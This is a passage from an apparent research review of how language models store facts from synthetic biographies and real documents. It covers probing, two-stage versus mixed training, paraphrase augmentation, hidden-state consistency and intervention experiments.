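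In their calculation of the first fine-tuning step, the update makes *p* lower the scores of the relation phrases. The model becomes less likely to follow "Anya" with "was born in", which makes the answer more likely. This adjustment isn't specific to any person, so it also works for held-out people whose biographies used the same phrases. But if no fine-tuning question involves a person whose biography used "hails from", the model may still produce that phrase instead of the answer for others whose biographies used it.

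This is the covering condition. Fine-tuning doesn't have to revisit every fact, but it has to cover enough of the phrases through which the model learned the facts. With *n* fine-tuning questions, the theory bounds the error on the remaining facts by

*M* exp(−*nK*² / 2*M*²)

provided that *n* is also at least a constant times *M*. The formula has the shape of a standard bound on sampling. A given phrase belongs to about *nK*/*M* of the people in the questions, and the bound limits the chance that some phrase turns up less than half as often as expected.

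Suppose there are 50 phrases. With one phrase per fact, it takes about 42,600 questions to bring the bound down to 1%. With five phrases per fact, about 1,700 are enough, because each question covers five phrases and *K* is squared in the bound. If there are 100 phrases and each fact still has five, it takes about 7,400. These are upper limits, and the number actually needed could be much lower. If *nK*/*M* is too small, the theory predicts that the model may fail on a constant share of the facts it has stored.

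Extraction gets easier when each person has more versions (a higher *K*), but harder when the whole dataset uses a wider range of phrases (a higher *M*) and *K* stays the same. The reworded biographies raise *K* from one to two or five, while *M* stays at about 50 per attribute.

Xu and Chen found these trends in both their simplified model and a 12-layer GPT-2, each trained on artificial five-token sentences. Accuracy on unseen questions rose with *K* and with the number of fine-tuning questions, and it fell as the set of phrases grew. GPT-2 also did better with more phrasings and more questions when they trained it from scratch on real films and their directors. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B on questions about capitals. It answered 26.4% of the test questions correctly when the fine-tuning questions covered places with many Wikipedia page views, and 20.9% when they covered obscure places.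 This gap fits the theory, but better-known places differ in many ways besides the number of phrases that describe them.

A two-layer transformer depends similarly on relation cues when the cue is not a single phrase. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) gave 256 subjects eight attributes each. Eighty filler tokens separated a subject from its attribute, and only the statistical pattern of the filler indicated which attribute would follow. The model learned to recall the facts from these sequences.

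They then removed the filler and indicated the attribute by example. For instance, a prompt might pair Niagara Falls with Canada and the Colosseum with Italy, then end with the Parthenon, where the correct answer is Greece. Accuracy was close to zero. After fine-tuning on such prompts for half of the subjects, the model could also answer for the other half. The facts about those subjects came from pretraining, so fine-tuning had taught the model to recognize the relation from examples. But the initial failure doesn't show that the subject's hidden state lacked the attributes, because in pretraining a subject was always followed by filler.

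### Where the theory fits the biographies

Xu and Chen's theory is closer to the name-only account than it first appears. Each relation phrase appears in many people's biographies, so only Anya's name can identify her employer. The phrase helps determine whether the model gives the answer or continues the sentence.

The query-based probe also closely resembles a question in the theory, with the adjustable end token acting as *p*, so its success fits both accounts. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude from their probes that the model doesn't use contextual information from the biographies to extract an attribute. But the model could extract an attribute without using details such as the person's birthday and university, and still need a cue for the relation.

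The two accounts conflict over why fixed biographies fail. BioS has about 50 sentence templates per attribute, and fine-tuning includes 50,000 questions about each attribute. Even with one version per fact, the theory's error bound is about 0.2%, so nearly every answer should be right. But models trained on one biography per person answer fewer than one in ten questions about held-out people. Poor coverage of the phrases therefore probably doesn't explain the failure, unless the theory's unspecified constants are enormous.

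A more likely reason is that the theory leaves out the possibility of predicting a fact from other attributes. Each of its sentences contains only one fact, so the model has no birthday or university from which to predict an employer. The theory describes what happens once a model has stored a fact with the name and the relation, but not why a model might store it with other attributes instead. The proof also assumes that all tokens have perpendicular vectors, whose length must grow roughly with the cube of the number of facts. Real models have much shorter vectors and probably represent "was born in" and "hails from" in similar ways, so training on one phrase may partly cover the other. This could be why augmentation also helps in bioR, where Llama wrote the entries and few sentences share exact wording.

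The celebrity experiment shows the same gap in the theory. The theory predicts that training on questions about frequently described people helps with questions about rarely described ones, because their biographies share phrases, but it doesn't explain why the model stores facts about the rarely described people differently. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes detected that change before the model had trained on any questions, so it came from pretraining, not from better coverage in fine-tuning.

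## What does the storage layout predict about answering questions after fine-tuning?

If a model retrieves Anya's employer through her birthday and university, it should fail when a question contains only her name, even after learning to answer thousands of similar questions. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with two-stage training, first on biographies, then on questions.

With one fixed entry per person, the model answered 9.7% of the questions about held-out people correctly. The model had memorized the biographies with over 99% accuracy, so poor learning can't explain the low score. After full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, it also answered almost every question about the people in the fine-tuning half.

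The 9.7% average overstates how well the model did on most attributes. A companion paper, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), gives scores for individual attributes. The model got 1.1% of employers, 2.3% of universities and 4.0% of majors right, against base rates of 0.4%, 0.3% and 1.0%. It scored 13.8% on work cities, about what it would get by always answering New York. More than half of the average comes from the birth date, at 33%.

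Allen-Zhu and Li tried many settings to get fine-tuning to work. They pretrained a model with 682 million parameters, nearly 7,000 per person, and made 1,350 passes over the biographies. For full fine-tuning, they tried three learning rates and two penalties on large weights, and reported the best result. They also tried low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small change to some of the matrices, with ranks from 2 to 32 in the attention layers and up to 128 in the embeddings. Low-rank fine-tuning generally did better than full fine-tuning, especially with a large change to the embeddings, but no combination came close to extracting the facts.

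Low-rank fine-tuning is unlikely to have damaged the model's memory of the biographies, since it leaves the original weights intact. After the question stage, Zhang and colleagues' two-stage Llama model still completed 97.2% of the attributes in the biographies, but it answered only 35.9% of the questions about held-out people.

### How closely do probes and answers agree?

The same fine-tuning usually works much better on models pretrained on more varied text. Accuracy on held-out people is 41% with five rewordings per person (multi5), 70% with five shuffles of one wording (permute5), and 96.6% with five entries that are both reworded and shuffled (multi5 + permute). With French translations added, it is about 40%. But with a single shuffle (permute1), it is only 4.4%, lower than with no shuffle. In the fixed entries, the birth date always comes straight after the name. After one shuffle,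 the attribute in that position varies from person to person, and the model loses most of its ability to extract the birth date, the only attribute it could partly extract before.

Allen-Zhu and Li report that answer accuracy closely follows the accuracy of query-based probing, in which the probe reads an attribute given only the name. They conclude that a direct link between attribute and name is crucial for extraction. The table uses their position-based results to make a similar comparison for single attributes. It shows the probe's accuracy at the first position, before any attribute has appeared, and the share of correct answers after fine-tuning, both in percent.

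| Training entries | Employer, probe | Employer, answers | Major, probe | Major, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multi2 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 18.9 | 26.1 |
| multi5 | 5.5 | 10.2 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| permute5 | 97.0 | 90.5 | 72.5 | 64.9 |
| permute2 + fullname | 91.9 | 87.9 | 65.3 | 64.0 |
| multi2 + permute | 93.3 | 83.3 | 99.5 | 96.7 |
| multi5 + fullname | 98.1 | 91.9 | 99.3 | 96.1 |
| multi5 + permute | 99.9 | 95.1 | 100 | 97.7 |

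The probe's accuracy and the fine-tuned model's accuracy at answering questions are never more than ten points apart. Where the probe does better, part of the gap is probably due to scoring, because the probe only has to predict the first token, while the model's answer has to match in full.

The differences within a row are more informative than those between rows. In the permute5 model, the probe recovers the employer far more often than the major, even though there are more possible employers than majors, and the fine-tuned model also answers questions about the employer correctly more often. The variety of the text can't explain this gap, because the program shuffled the two facts equally often.

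Probe accuracy and question-answering accuracy are also close in the half-way case, where each person has one fixed entry that repeats the full name. The probe identifies the employer for 53.1% of people from the position just before the birth city, and the fine-tuned model answers 50.5% of the employer questions correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li report only averages, so we can't tell whether these are the same people. If they are, the case for storage on the name is much stronger.

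We should expect some agreement between the probe and question-answering results, because the query-based probe also trains a change to the embeddings, which makes it a kind of small-scale fine-tuning. The question-answering runs change the embeddings more and also make a small change to the attention layers. The comparison is still somewhat informative, because these larger changes could have let fine-tuning recover facts that a probe narrowly missed. On fixed entries it recovered almost none. On reworded entries it recovered a few more, as the first two rows of the table show.

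Work city is an exception to this pattern. In the multi5 + fullname model, a probe at the first position predicts it correctly 58.8% of the time, but the fine-tuned model correctly answers only 26.8% of the questions about it. With multi2 + fullname, the figures are 66.2% and 35.3%. The city can be partly predicted from the employer, which helps the probe, but to answer a question about the city alone, the model must infer the city from the employer without first writing the company's name.

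The companion paper tests this explanation with double questions. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the multi5 + fullname model answers almost perfectly when a question asks for the employer and then the city, but its accuracy drops drastically when the question asks for the city first. So an attribute can be readable at the name, through another attribute, and still be hard to extract. Shuffling removes the problem, and the multi5 + permute model gets 98.7% of work cities right.

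### Facts near the start of a text are easier to extract

In the fixed entries, the model scores far higher on the birth date than on the other attributes, and the birth date is the only one it has to predict without any earlier attribute. This fits the idea that the model stores the date on the name, but 33% is still a low score. A probe at "has her birthday on" reads the month with 100% accuracy. Part of the difference may be that a correct answer also needs the day and year. The model may also have tied the date to the name and that exact phrase together, and the question doesn't contain the phrase.

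Zhang and colleagues found a similar slope in pretrained models that they fine-tuned on 10,000 fixed biographies and then on questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about held-out people for each attribute, in the order the biographies state them.

| Two-stage model | Birth date | Birth city | University | Job | Employer | Blood type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 78.9 | 47.8 | 21.7 | 19.1 | 16.4 | 31.3 |
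| Pythia 2.8B | 9.2 | 17.2 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 19.7 |

The rise at the end is weak evidence because there are only eight common blood types, so a blind guess would be right about one time in eight. Pythia's low score for the birth date is harder to explain, and it means that a model may fail to extract a fact even when it comes first. Llama does much better overall than the 2023 models did on fixed entries, perhaps because it had learned from ordinary text how to recall facts about people.

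Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the question format caused the difficulty. They trained a linear readout to predict a person's job from hidden states on questions, then applied it to hidden states on biographies. The readout's accuracy on questions was very different from its accuracy on the whole biography up to the job, but within ten points of its accuracy on just the person's name and the sentence about the job. The difficulty therefore has little to do with turning a statement into a question. They attribute it to the length of the preceding text or the late position of the fact, which chained storage would also predict.

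In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) moved a fact and left everything else alone, which none of the experiments above did. They trained Llama 2 models on invented biographies of 3,000 people with nine attributes each, and on about 2,400 Wikipedia summaries of films from 2023. In one series of runs, they moved the first sentence of every document to the second, third or a later position, and trained a new model for each position. Accuracy on the same questions about that sentence fell markedly as it moved later in the document.

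They then left the film summaries in their original order and scored the answers by the position of the sentence containing the fact. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

| Model and training | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary | 40.9 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| 7B, with noise | 60.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 21.3 |
| 70B, ordinary | 65.3 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
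| 70B, with noise | 70.8 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 39.5 | 38.0 | 36.0 |

Some of the drop after the first sentence occurs because film summaries open with simple facts such as the director's name. In the "with noise" rows, the training program replaced some input tokens with random ones but left the prediction targets unchanged. This makes the earlier text a less reliable clue, much as having several versions of a person's biography does. With noise, moving a sentence back lowered the 70B model's score by less than two points.

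Saito and colleagues also measured how well the models could predict the moved sentence without the text before it. Every model predicted the sentence almost perfectly in its place in the document. Without the preceding text, the sentence was harder to predict the later in the document it had appeared during training, especially for the model without noise. Doubling the length of training helped that model predict first sentences but did little for the rest.

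ChatGPT also wrote four new versions of each summary. Average accuracy rose from 14.9% to 21.9%, but accuracy for facts after the fifth sentence rose only from 10.7% to 13.2%. The new versions mostly kept the original sentence order. The biography models show the same weakness, since five rewordings with a fixed sentence order leave employer accuracy at 10.2%.

Saito and colleagues mixed documents and questions throughout training, so the effect of position isn't confined to two-stage training. (On fixed biographies, mixing had served Allen-Zhu and Li much better.)

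### Does storage on the name cause the correct answers?

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that three conditions are equivalent: the training text is augmented, the model stores attributes almost entirely on names, and fine-tuning can extract those attributes. This is too strong as strict logic. Many of their models lie in between, with an attribute readable for half of the people and extractable for about half. In the celebrity experiment, people with a single entry also had attributes that were both readable from the name and extractable. The link between augmentation and storage therefore holds for a dataset as a whole, not for each person in it. The celebrity result is still consistent with a link between storage and extraction, because both improved together.

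Whenever question answering and the readability of attributes at the name improved together, Allen-Zhu and Li had changed the training text. The experiments show that varied text causes both improvements, but not that readability at the name causes the better answers. Varied text could also make a model better at handling unfamiliar wording, which would help with questions however the model stores the facts. The comparison of employer and major within one model makes this less plausible as a full explanation, but ruling it out would require changing the hidden states directly.

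Zhang and colleagues say they have causal evidence. They trained a linear readout on questions about the fine-tuning half, froze it, and applied it to held-out people at layer 26 of 28 in the Llama model. They measured

(*A*_bio − *A*_question) / *A*_bio

where *A*_bio is the readout's accuracy after the biography text and *A*_question is its accuracy after the question. The ratio is the share of readable facts that are lost when the question takes the place of the biography. In the two-stage model, most of them are lost. Since the readout is the same in both cases, the hidden states must differ.

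That rules out a fault in the last step, from hidden state to answer. It doesn't identify an earlier cause, because Zhang and colleagues compared two hidden states without altering either. If Anya's job is missing from the hidden state just before the answer, the model will almost certainly answer wrongly, no matter why it's missing.

They also compared the directions of the two hidden states. For the job, only 20% of held-out people in the two-stage model had states similar enough to pass a threshold that separates successful from failed recall. However, the comparison uses only some dimensions, chosen partly because the states differed along them in failed cases and matched in successful ones. Some of the clean separation therefore comes from how the dimensions were chosen.

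Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, did intervene on models trained on invented biographies, for a different purpose. They further trained four language models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about their university or employer. When a prompt asked for the disputed fact, they replaced one attention layer's output at the last token with its output from a prompt about someone else, for whom the other answer was correct. At the most effective layer, this switched the answer 23.5% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 72.6% in Llama-3.2 1B. The most effective layers were all near the end of the network.

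At the last token, the model combines everything it has retrieved, from any source, so these switches can't show whether the fact came from the name. To test that, Pham and colleagues would have had to replace the hidden state at the name and compare models trained on fixed and on varied entries. Agarwal's exchanges of "Japan" and "France" come closer to this test, but those models had learned their facts from ordinary text, where nobody controlled how much the descriptions varied.

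### A test with real facts

Mehri and Schütze instead studied facts that models had learned on their own. In 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, they measured how well a linear probe could read each of 70 relations, then built a new relation from each one by giving every answer a random label. In the relation from places to continents, for example, Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on sentences from an imaginary novel, which said that the emblem of Paris shows a crab but did not mention continents. They then tested places that were not in the fine-tuning data. If a model can use its stored knowledge of Paris and Munich, learning "crab" for Paris should lead it to choose "crab" for Munich too.

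All the models learned the labels of the fine-tuning subjects perfectly, so they differed only in how well they applied the labels to new subjects. Within each model, success on new subjects correlated with linear readability across the 70 relations (*r* = 0.87 to 0.92). Mehri and Schütze controlled for how accurately the model recalled the original relation, how many answers and fine-tuning subjects the relation had, and how often the subjects appear in a large pretraining corpus. With all four controls at once, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82. Replacing the animal labels with labels from 13 other categories made hardly any difference in the one model they tried.

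A model's recall accuracy on the original relation correlated with success at 0.63 to 0.74, but this fell to 0.40 to 0.58 once the researchers controlled for linear readability. A model may therefore state facts correctly and still be unable to build on them, much as the biography models recite facts that they can't use to answer questions.

The fine-tuned models' mistakes also suggest that fine-tuning draws on the same information as the probe, though most of the mistakes have some other explanation or none. The models made 37,571 errors on new subjects, and each wrong label can be translated back into an answer to the original question. If a model chooses "zebra" for Munich, it has treated Munich as a place in Asia. Mehri and Schütze credited each error to whatever would have predicted it, and split the credit when several explanations fitted. The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted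 for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among the subjects. The original model's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

This is still a correlation, and here too the two measures are closely related. The probe and the fine-tuned model both learn from the same subjects to sort new ones into groups, so a relation that is easy for one is likely to be easy for the other. For example, a place name that sounds Japanese helps both. The companion paper includes a similar test on the invented biographies, which don't have that problem. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary number from 0 to 99 and fine-tuned the model to answer with the number. The model did this well for held-out people when the biographies were well augmented.

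### What a readable attribute does not give

After fine-tuning, the model can do little more with a stored attribute than rename it. The multi5 + permute model gives almost every birth date and 98% of majors correctly. In the companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned it on questions that require one further step. The table shows percent accuracy on held-out people. In the last column, the model first writes down the attribute, such as "October" or "Communications", and then answers.

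| Question | Base rate | Direct answer, 10,000 people in training | Direct answer, 50,000 | Attribute written first, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0 | 75.9 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Was one person born in a later month than another? | 54.2 | 65.4 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| What is the major's number modulo 5? | 20.0 | 23.6 | 31.6 | 99.3 |
| Does one person's major have a higher number than another's? | 50.5 | 52.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
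| What is the difference between the two numbers? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

Although only 12 months need to be classified as even or odd, 10,000 examples raised the model's accuracy only halfway from guessing to perfect. For majors, direct answers were barely better than guessing, and in a larger experiment even 2.5 million examples of comparisons made little difference. Fine-tuning first on plain questions, such as which major a person studied, didn't help. Examples that state the attribute before the answer helped only when the model also wrote down the attribute during the test.

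This is a little puzzling given the probe results. If a linear classifier can separate 100 majors, another one could in principle sort them into five groups, and the fine-tuning data covers 50,000 people. Evidently fine-tuning doesn't produce that classifier. Linear readability predicts well whether a model can reproduce or rename a fact, but not whether it can do anything else with the fact in a single step.

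A model can also fail to recall part of an attribute separately from the rest. A model that correctly gives Anya's full birth date, "October 2, 1996", may do badly when a question asks only for the year. In training, the year always followed the month and day. About 300 people share each combination of month and day, so the model must still be using her name to recall the year. But it also seems to need the month and day as a cue, so the year depends on earlier text within the same attribute. The probes would not have revealed this dependence, because for birth dates they predict only the month.

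A model that stores facts on a person's name almost always fails to find the name from the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model all six of a person's attributes and asked only for the first name. Accuracy on held-out people was near zero for all 16 versions of the biographies, including those that were reworded, shuffled and full of names. It improved only when they moved the name after some of the attributes in the training text. If the name always comes first, a left-to-right model never has to predict it from the attributes, so training doesn't teach it to store "Anya" on her birthday and employer.

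Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that language models can't serve as databases has strong support for ordinary left-to-right training, but it is too broad for language models in general. Llama could often supply a name from three attributes after Pan and colleagues trained it to restore partly hidden biographies, though there were only 100 people to choose from.

Large commercial models had the same weaknesses, at least for a while. GPT-4 knew the birth dates of 99% of 4,779 celebrities with Wikipedia biographies. According to a shortened version of the companion paper, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 correctly answered whether a celebrity was born in an even month only 50.7% of the time. It identified which of two people was born earlier 81.6% of the time over all pairs, but 52.3% of the time when both were born between 1900 and 1910. It could name a celebrity from their birth date,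 birth city and occupation 42% of the time. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 405B still failed on examples of this kind in October 2024, and later reported the same for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 and 3.7. These are individual examples, not error rates, and the models are now old. Newer models usually reason in writing before they answer, which is what helped the small biography models succeed on questions about months and majors. A model that first writes out two birth dates can easily compare them.

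Written reasoning helps less with reverse search, because the model needs to write down something that leads back to the name. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by recalling the verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number, but most texts aren't numbered. Nearly all of Calderon and colleagues' models had trouble with reversed questions in 2026, which suggests that the asymmetry persists.

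## Why can training on questions and biographies together succeed without paraphrases?

One fixed biography per person is enough if training includes the questions from the start. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a model from random weights on biographies and questions together, again with questions about only half of the people. The model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, compared with 9.7% after two-stage training on the same biographies. On bioR, the biographies written by Llama, it correctly answered 77.7%.

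This seems to conflict with the idea that fixed text leads to chained storage. Suppose Anya Briar Forger is among the held-out people. The model never trains on a question about her, and in the only text that mentions her, her birthday and university still come before her employer. The model could still tie her employer to those earlier facts, yet it can usually recall the employer without them. Augmentation makes little difference here, although it matters a great deal in two-stage training.

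### The questions come first

Each training sequence of 512 tokens held either biographies or questions with their answers, and in the main runs 80% of the tokens came from questions. The total amount of training stayed the same, so the model made about 108 passes over the biographies instead of 540. It still predicted the attributes in them with well over 99% accuracy.

Allen-Zhu and Li tracked the model's accuracy on each half of the people during training. Accuracy rose first on questions about the training half, then on those same people's biographies. Accuracy on the held-out people's biographies rose much later, and the model began to answer questions about them only after that. They compare this to a student who studies for a test from past exam papers and then goes to the textbook for the answers.

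To answer a question, the model has to get from the name to the employer without any other attributes. Once it can do this for 50,000 people, it can predict their employers in the biographies the same way, which would explain why it learns those biographies next. When it then learns Anya's biography, storing her employer so that it can be recalled from her name in the same way may be quicker than tying it to the earlier text. The people with questions would then have the same effect as the celebrities, whose varied biographies changed how the model stored facts about everyone else. The accuracy curves fit this explanation, but they don't show where the model stores the facts.

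The data mixture may also partly explain why the model learns from the questions first. If a question and its answer take about 20 tokens, the model trained on each question roughly 500 times, about five times as often as on each biography. When Allen-Zhu and Li increased the share of questions, accuracy on held-out people improved, especially when the biographies had little augmentation. They take this as further evidence of that order. But an 80% share is far from normal practice, and they note that only 2% of the training tokens for Meta's Llama came from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

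*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) reports a similar result for models with 20 to 210 million parameters. After joint training on biographies and questions, the models scored around 80% on unseen questions, by a measure that gives partial credit. They learned to answer questions sooner about people whose biographies appeared more often, but by the end all groups had similar scores.

Mixed training doesn't work well for every model. The BERT-like model did only slightly better with it than with two-stage training, and still did poorly on attributes such as "Bellevue, WA".

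### Do the biography and the question lead to the same hidden state?

Zhang and colleagues looked for the reason inside the models they had fine-tuned on fixed biographies. They report that their Llama model answered 74.7% of the questions about held-out people after mixed training, compared with 35.9% after two-stage training. Pythia answered 48.9%, compared with 10.5%. In the Llama model, mixing helped most with facts that had earlier text to depend on. It added about 55 points for the job, which comes fourth in every entry, and about 10 for the birth date, which comes first.

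They start from the observation that the model has to reach the same answer from two inputs, the biography up to the job and the question about the job. If both produce similar hidden states just before the answer, whatever the model learned from the biography will also work for the question. So they take the two states near the top of the network and keep only the directions that matter for recall. They then calculate the cosine similarity

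cos(*q*, *b*) = *q* · *b* / (|*q*| |*b*|)

where *q* comes from the question and *b* from the biography. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. This is representation consistency.

For the job, 76% of held-out people were above the threshold for successful recall after mixed training, compared with 20% after two-stage training. These percentages are almost the same as the models' accuracies on the job questions, which were 74.5% and 19.1%. Zhang and colleagues chose the directions partly to separate successes from failures, so the measure may add little information beyond the accuracies.

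Their other measure, the inconsistency-induced failure ratio, is the share of readable facts lost when the question replaces the biography. If, among 1,000 held-out people, the readout finds the job of 900 from the biography but only 300 from the question, the ratio is (900 − 300)/900, or 67%. If it finds 810 from the question, the ratio is 10%. Because the ratio compares totals, a person whose job is readable only from the question cancels out one whose job is readable only from the biography. In the Llama model, mixed training kept the ratio low for every attribute.

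### Do the two tasks pull in the same direction?

To explain why the states match, Zhang and colleagues compare gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to a hidden state is the direction in which a small change to that state would increase the loss fastest, and training pushes the state the opposite way. For each held-out person, they calculated one gradient for the biography and one for the question. They used the question gradients only for measurement, and the model never trained on those questions. Gradient consistency is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, in the same selected directions as before. When it is close to 1, a change that improves the prediction in the biography also improves the answer to the question.

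During mixed training, gradient consistency stayed at about 0.8 to 1.0 for people whose job the model recalled correctly. In two-stage training, the gradients diverged sharply while the model was learning the biographies. Consistency jumped when training on the questions began, but remained below 0.7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a joint loss pulls both states towards the same target, whereas applying the two losses one after the other pulls them towards different targets.

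The trouble is that similar states produce similar gradients anyway. Zhang and colleagues treat the top of the network as approximately a linear readout, with a weight vector *w*ᵥ for each token *v*. Under that approximation, the gradient for a correct token *a* is

Σᵥ *P*(*v*) *w*ᵥ − *w*ₐ

where *P*(*v*) is the probability the model currently gives to *v*. The biography and the question have the same correct answer, so *w*ₐ is the same in both, and the rest depends only on what the model predicts. If the two hidden states are identical, the gradients must be identical too. Matching gradients could therefore be a result of matching states as easily as their cause, and the fact that the two rise and fall together can't settle which.

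Zhang and colleagues also searched for the weights responsible. Using a sample of 20 people, they listed the weights that biographies had changed most and the weights that questions had changed most. The shared parameters are the weights on both lists. They then looked for a minimal set of fine-tuned weights that would restore nearly all of the model's recall when transplanted into the original Llama. After mixed training, that set had 5.08 million weights, including 0.47 million shared parameters. When they reset the shared parameters to their original values and searched again without them, accuracy was 58.2 points lower. In the two-stage model, there were 0.38 million shared parameters, and excluding them lowered accuracy by 27.6 points.

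Resetting these few weights tests their effect directly and shows that they matter a great deal. It is less clear that they explain the gap between the two models, because the two-stage model had less recall to lose. If the figures refer to held-out people, the shared parameters account for a little over three-quarters of the accuracy in both models.

### What the joint loss doesn't explain

The loss includes both the biography and the questions for people in the training half, but only the biography for Anya, who is held out. It doesn't penalize the model if a question about her produces a completely different hidden state, so the joint loss alone doesn't explain why the states match for held-out people.

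Zhang and colleagues suggest that a limited parameter budget pushes the model to use one solution for both formats. But the Llama model has about 3 billion parameters, and six attributes for 10,000 people come to only about 500,000 bits, so the budget was hardly tight. A likelier reason seems to be that extending a solution that already works for thousands of names should reduce the loss faster than building a new one. This would fit Zucchet and colleagues' finding that a model learns facts about people faster once it attends to the name.

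A joint loss isn't necessary either. With five reworded and shuffled entries per person, two-stage training reached 96.6% on held-out people, even though the model saw no questions until it had finished training on the biographies. Shuffled entries and mixed training both include text that requires the model to produce an attribute from a name without the other attributes. Questions provide such text for half of the people, and shuffling provides it whenever a new attribute comes directly after the name.

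So the consistency account complements the one based on storage layout. It describes what a usable layout looks like just before the answer, and the learning order suggests how questions could produce that layout. The four-input test also supports this view, though the relation words mattered there too, so these models may store facts on the name and relation together. This could be checked by measuring representation consistency in a two-stage model trained on shuffled, reworded entries. Consistency should be high there, despite the separate losses.

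A fixed readout only locates the difference in the hidden states, although Zhang and colleagues call the failure ratio causal evidence. Showing that the mismatch causes the failure requires removing the mismatch and testing whether the model answers correctly again.

### Changing the hidden state

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on invented countries and capitals. The first copy trained on 1,000 capitals written in five forms, including questions and dialogues, and the second trained on the same capitals written only as plain statements. Both copies then trained on 1,000 new capitals, written only as statements, and both could complete "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a form that neither had trained on, the first copy gave the right capital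 97.7% of the time and the second 0.0%. The second copy stayed at zero even after four times as much training on the new capitals.

This reverses two-stage training by putting the questions before the facts, and it suggests that the two don't have to be mixed as long as the model learns how questions work first. The earlier answers don't even have to be true. Averaged over two unfamiliar forms, accuracy was 1.2% after training on statements alone, 68.1% after training on wrong capitals, and 94.4% after training on currencies. The model carries over a way of retrieving facts, since a list of wrong capitals contains nothing useful about the new ones.

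Jang and colleagues then altered the hidden state just before the answer in the copy that had failed. Replacing it with the state from the statement form raised accuracy on the list form from zero to 96.3%. Adding one fixed direction instead worked nearly as well, at 92.1%. That direction was the same for every country, so it couldn't have supplied each country's capital, as the replacement state might have.

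They also trained a model on the usual statements while shifting this hidden state towards the one that a different form produces, and stopped the shift when training ended. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after normal training. This is the kind of evidence needed to support Zhang and colleagues' argument, because the intervention changed the state during learning.

But each of these facts is a single sentence, so the model had no birthday or university to rely on. The mismatch came from the last few words of the prompt, and the early training helped much less with forms whose endings were unlike any in that training (16.5% and 22.7%). In the biographies, the mismatch comes mainly from the long text before the fact, as Zhang and colleagues found when they shortened that text. Jang and colleagues therefore show that a mismatch can block recall, but not that it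 blocks recall of Anya's employer.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, intervened at the name instead. They fine-tuned models on biomedical and academic facts, then asked questions that combine two of them, such as which drug targets the protein found in a certain tissue. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model recalled 99.6% of the single biomedical facts but correctly answered only 12.4% of the combined questions. When they copied the hidden state at the subject's name from one layer to another, choosing the layers that worked best, accuracy rose to 50.4%. The model evidently had much of the information at the name, but in layers where later steps couldn't use it. The same method could test whether a two-stage biography model has Anya's employer at "Forger" in a layer the probes didn't read.

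### What a probe of a mixed-trained model would add

Allen-Zhu and Li probed only models pretrained on biographies alone, so it remains an inference that storage on the name explains the 86.6%. Position-based probing of the jointly trained model could test this on the same fixed entries. If the inference is right, a probe at the first position should recover the employers of held-out people, which it almost never does in the model trained only on biographies. If accuracy instead stays near the base rate until "She had a professional role at", while the model answers the questions correctly, then extraction doesn't require storage on the name alone.

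Probing at intervals during training would show whether employers become readable from held-out people's names as soon as the model learns their biographies, or only later, when it starts answering questions about them. If it happens later, the model would first have memorized the biographies in some other way and then reorganized what it had stored.

Such a probe should be both trained and tested on held-out people, because the model's training data included questions about the others. It should also omit the trained change to the embeddings. A mixed-trained model can already answer questions, so a small adjustment to the end token's embedding could act as a question.

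### Questions in the training of larger models

With real documents, the order of training matters too. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Llama 2 on 2023 Wikipedia pages about films. With the 7-billion-parameter model, training on documents and then on questions gave 30.3% correct answers about the test films, and mixing the documents and questions gave 39.4%. The best order gave 48.1%. It began with questions about other films, continued with those questions and their matching documents together, and then introduced the documents about the test films. Leaving out the matching documents gave 28.6%, so familiarity with the question format was not enough. The model, which had already been trained on questions from the web, seems to have gained from learning how questions relate to documents.

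In 2026, several groups put questions into pretraining on a much larger scale. *FineInstructions*, by Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, converted web documents into more than a billion instruction-answer pairs. Models pretrained only on these pairs gave better free-form answers than models pretrained on as many tokens of ordinary text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, rewriting documents as varied questions and answers gave an average benchmark score of 14.58, compared with 11.81 to 13.17 for four other kinds of rewriting. *It's All Training* describes models whose synthetic pretraining text already includes instructions and answer formats. Models of the same size pretrained on web text scored 11 to 17 points lower, even after a separate stage of instruction training.

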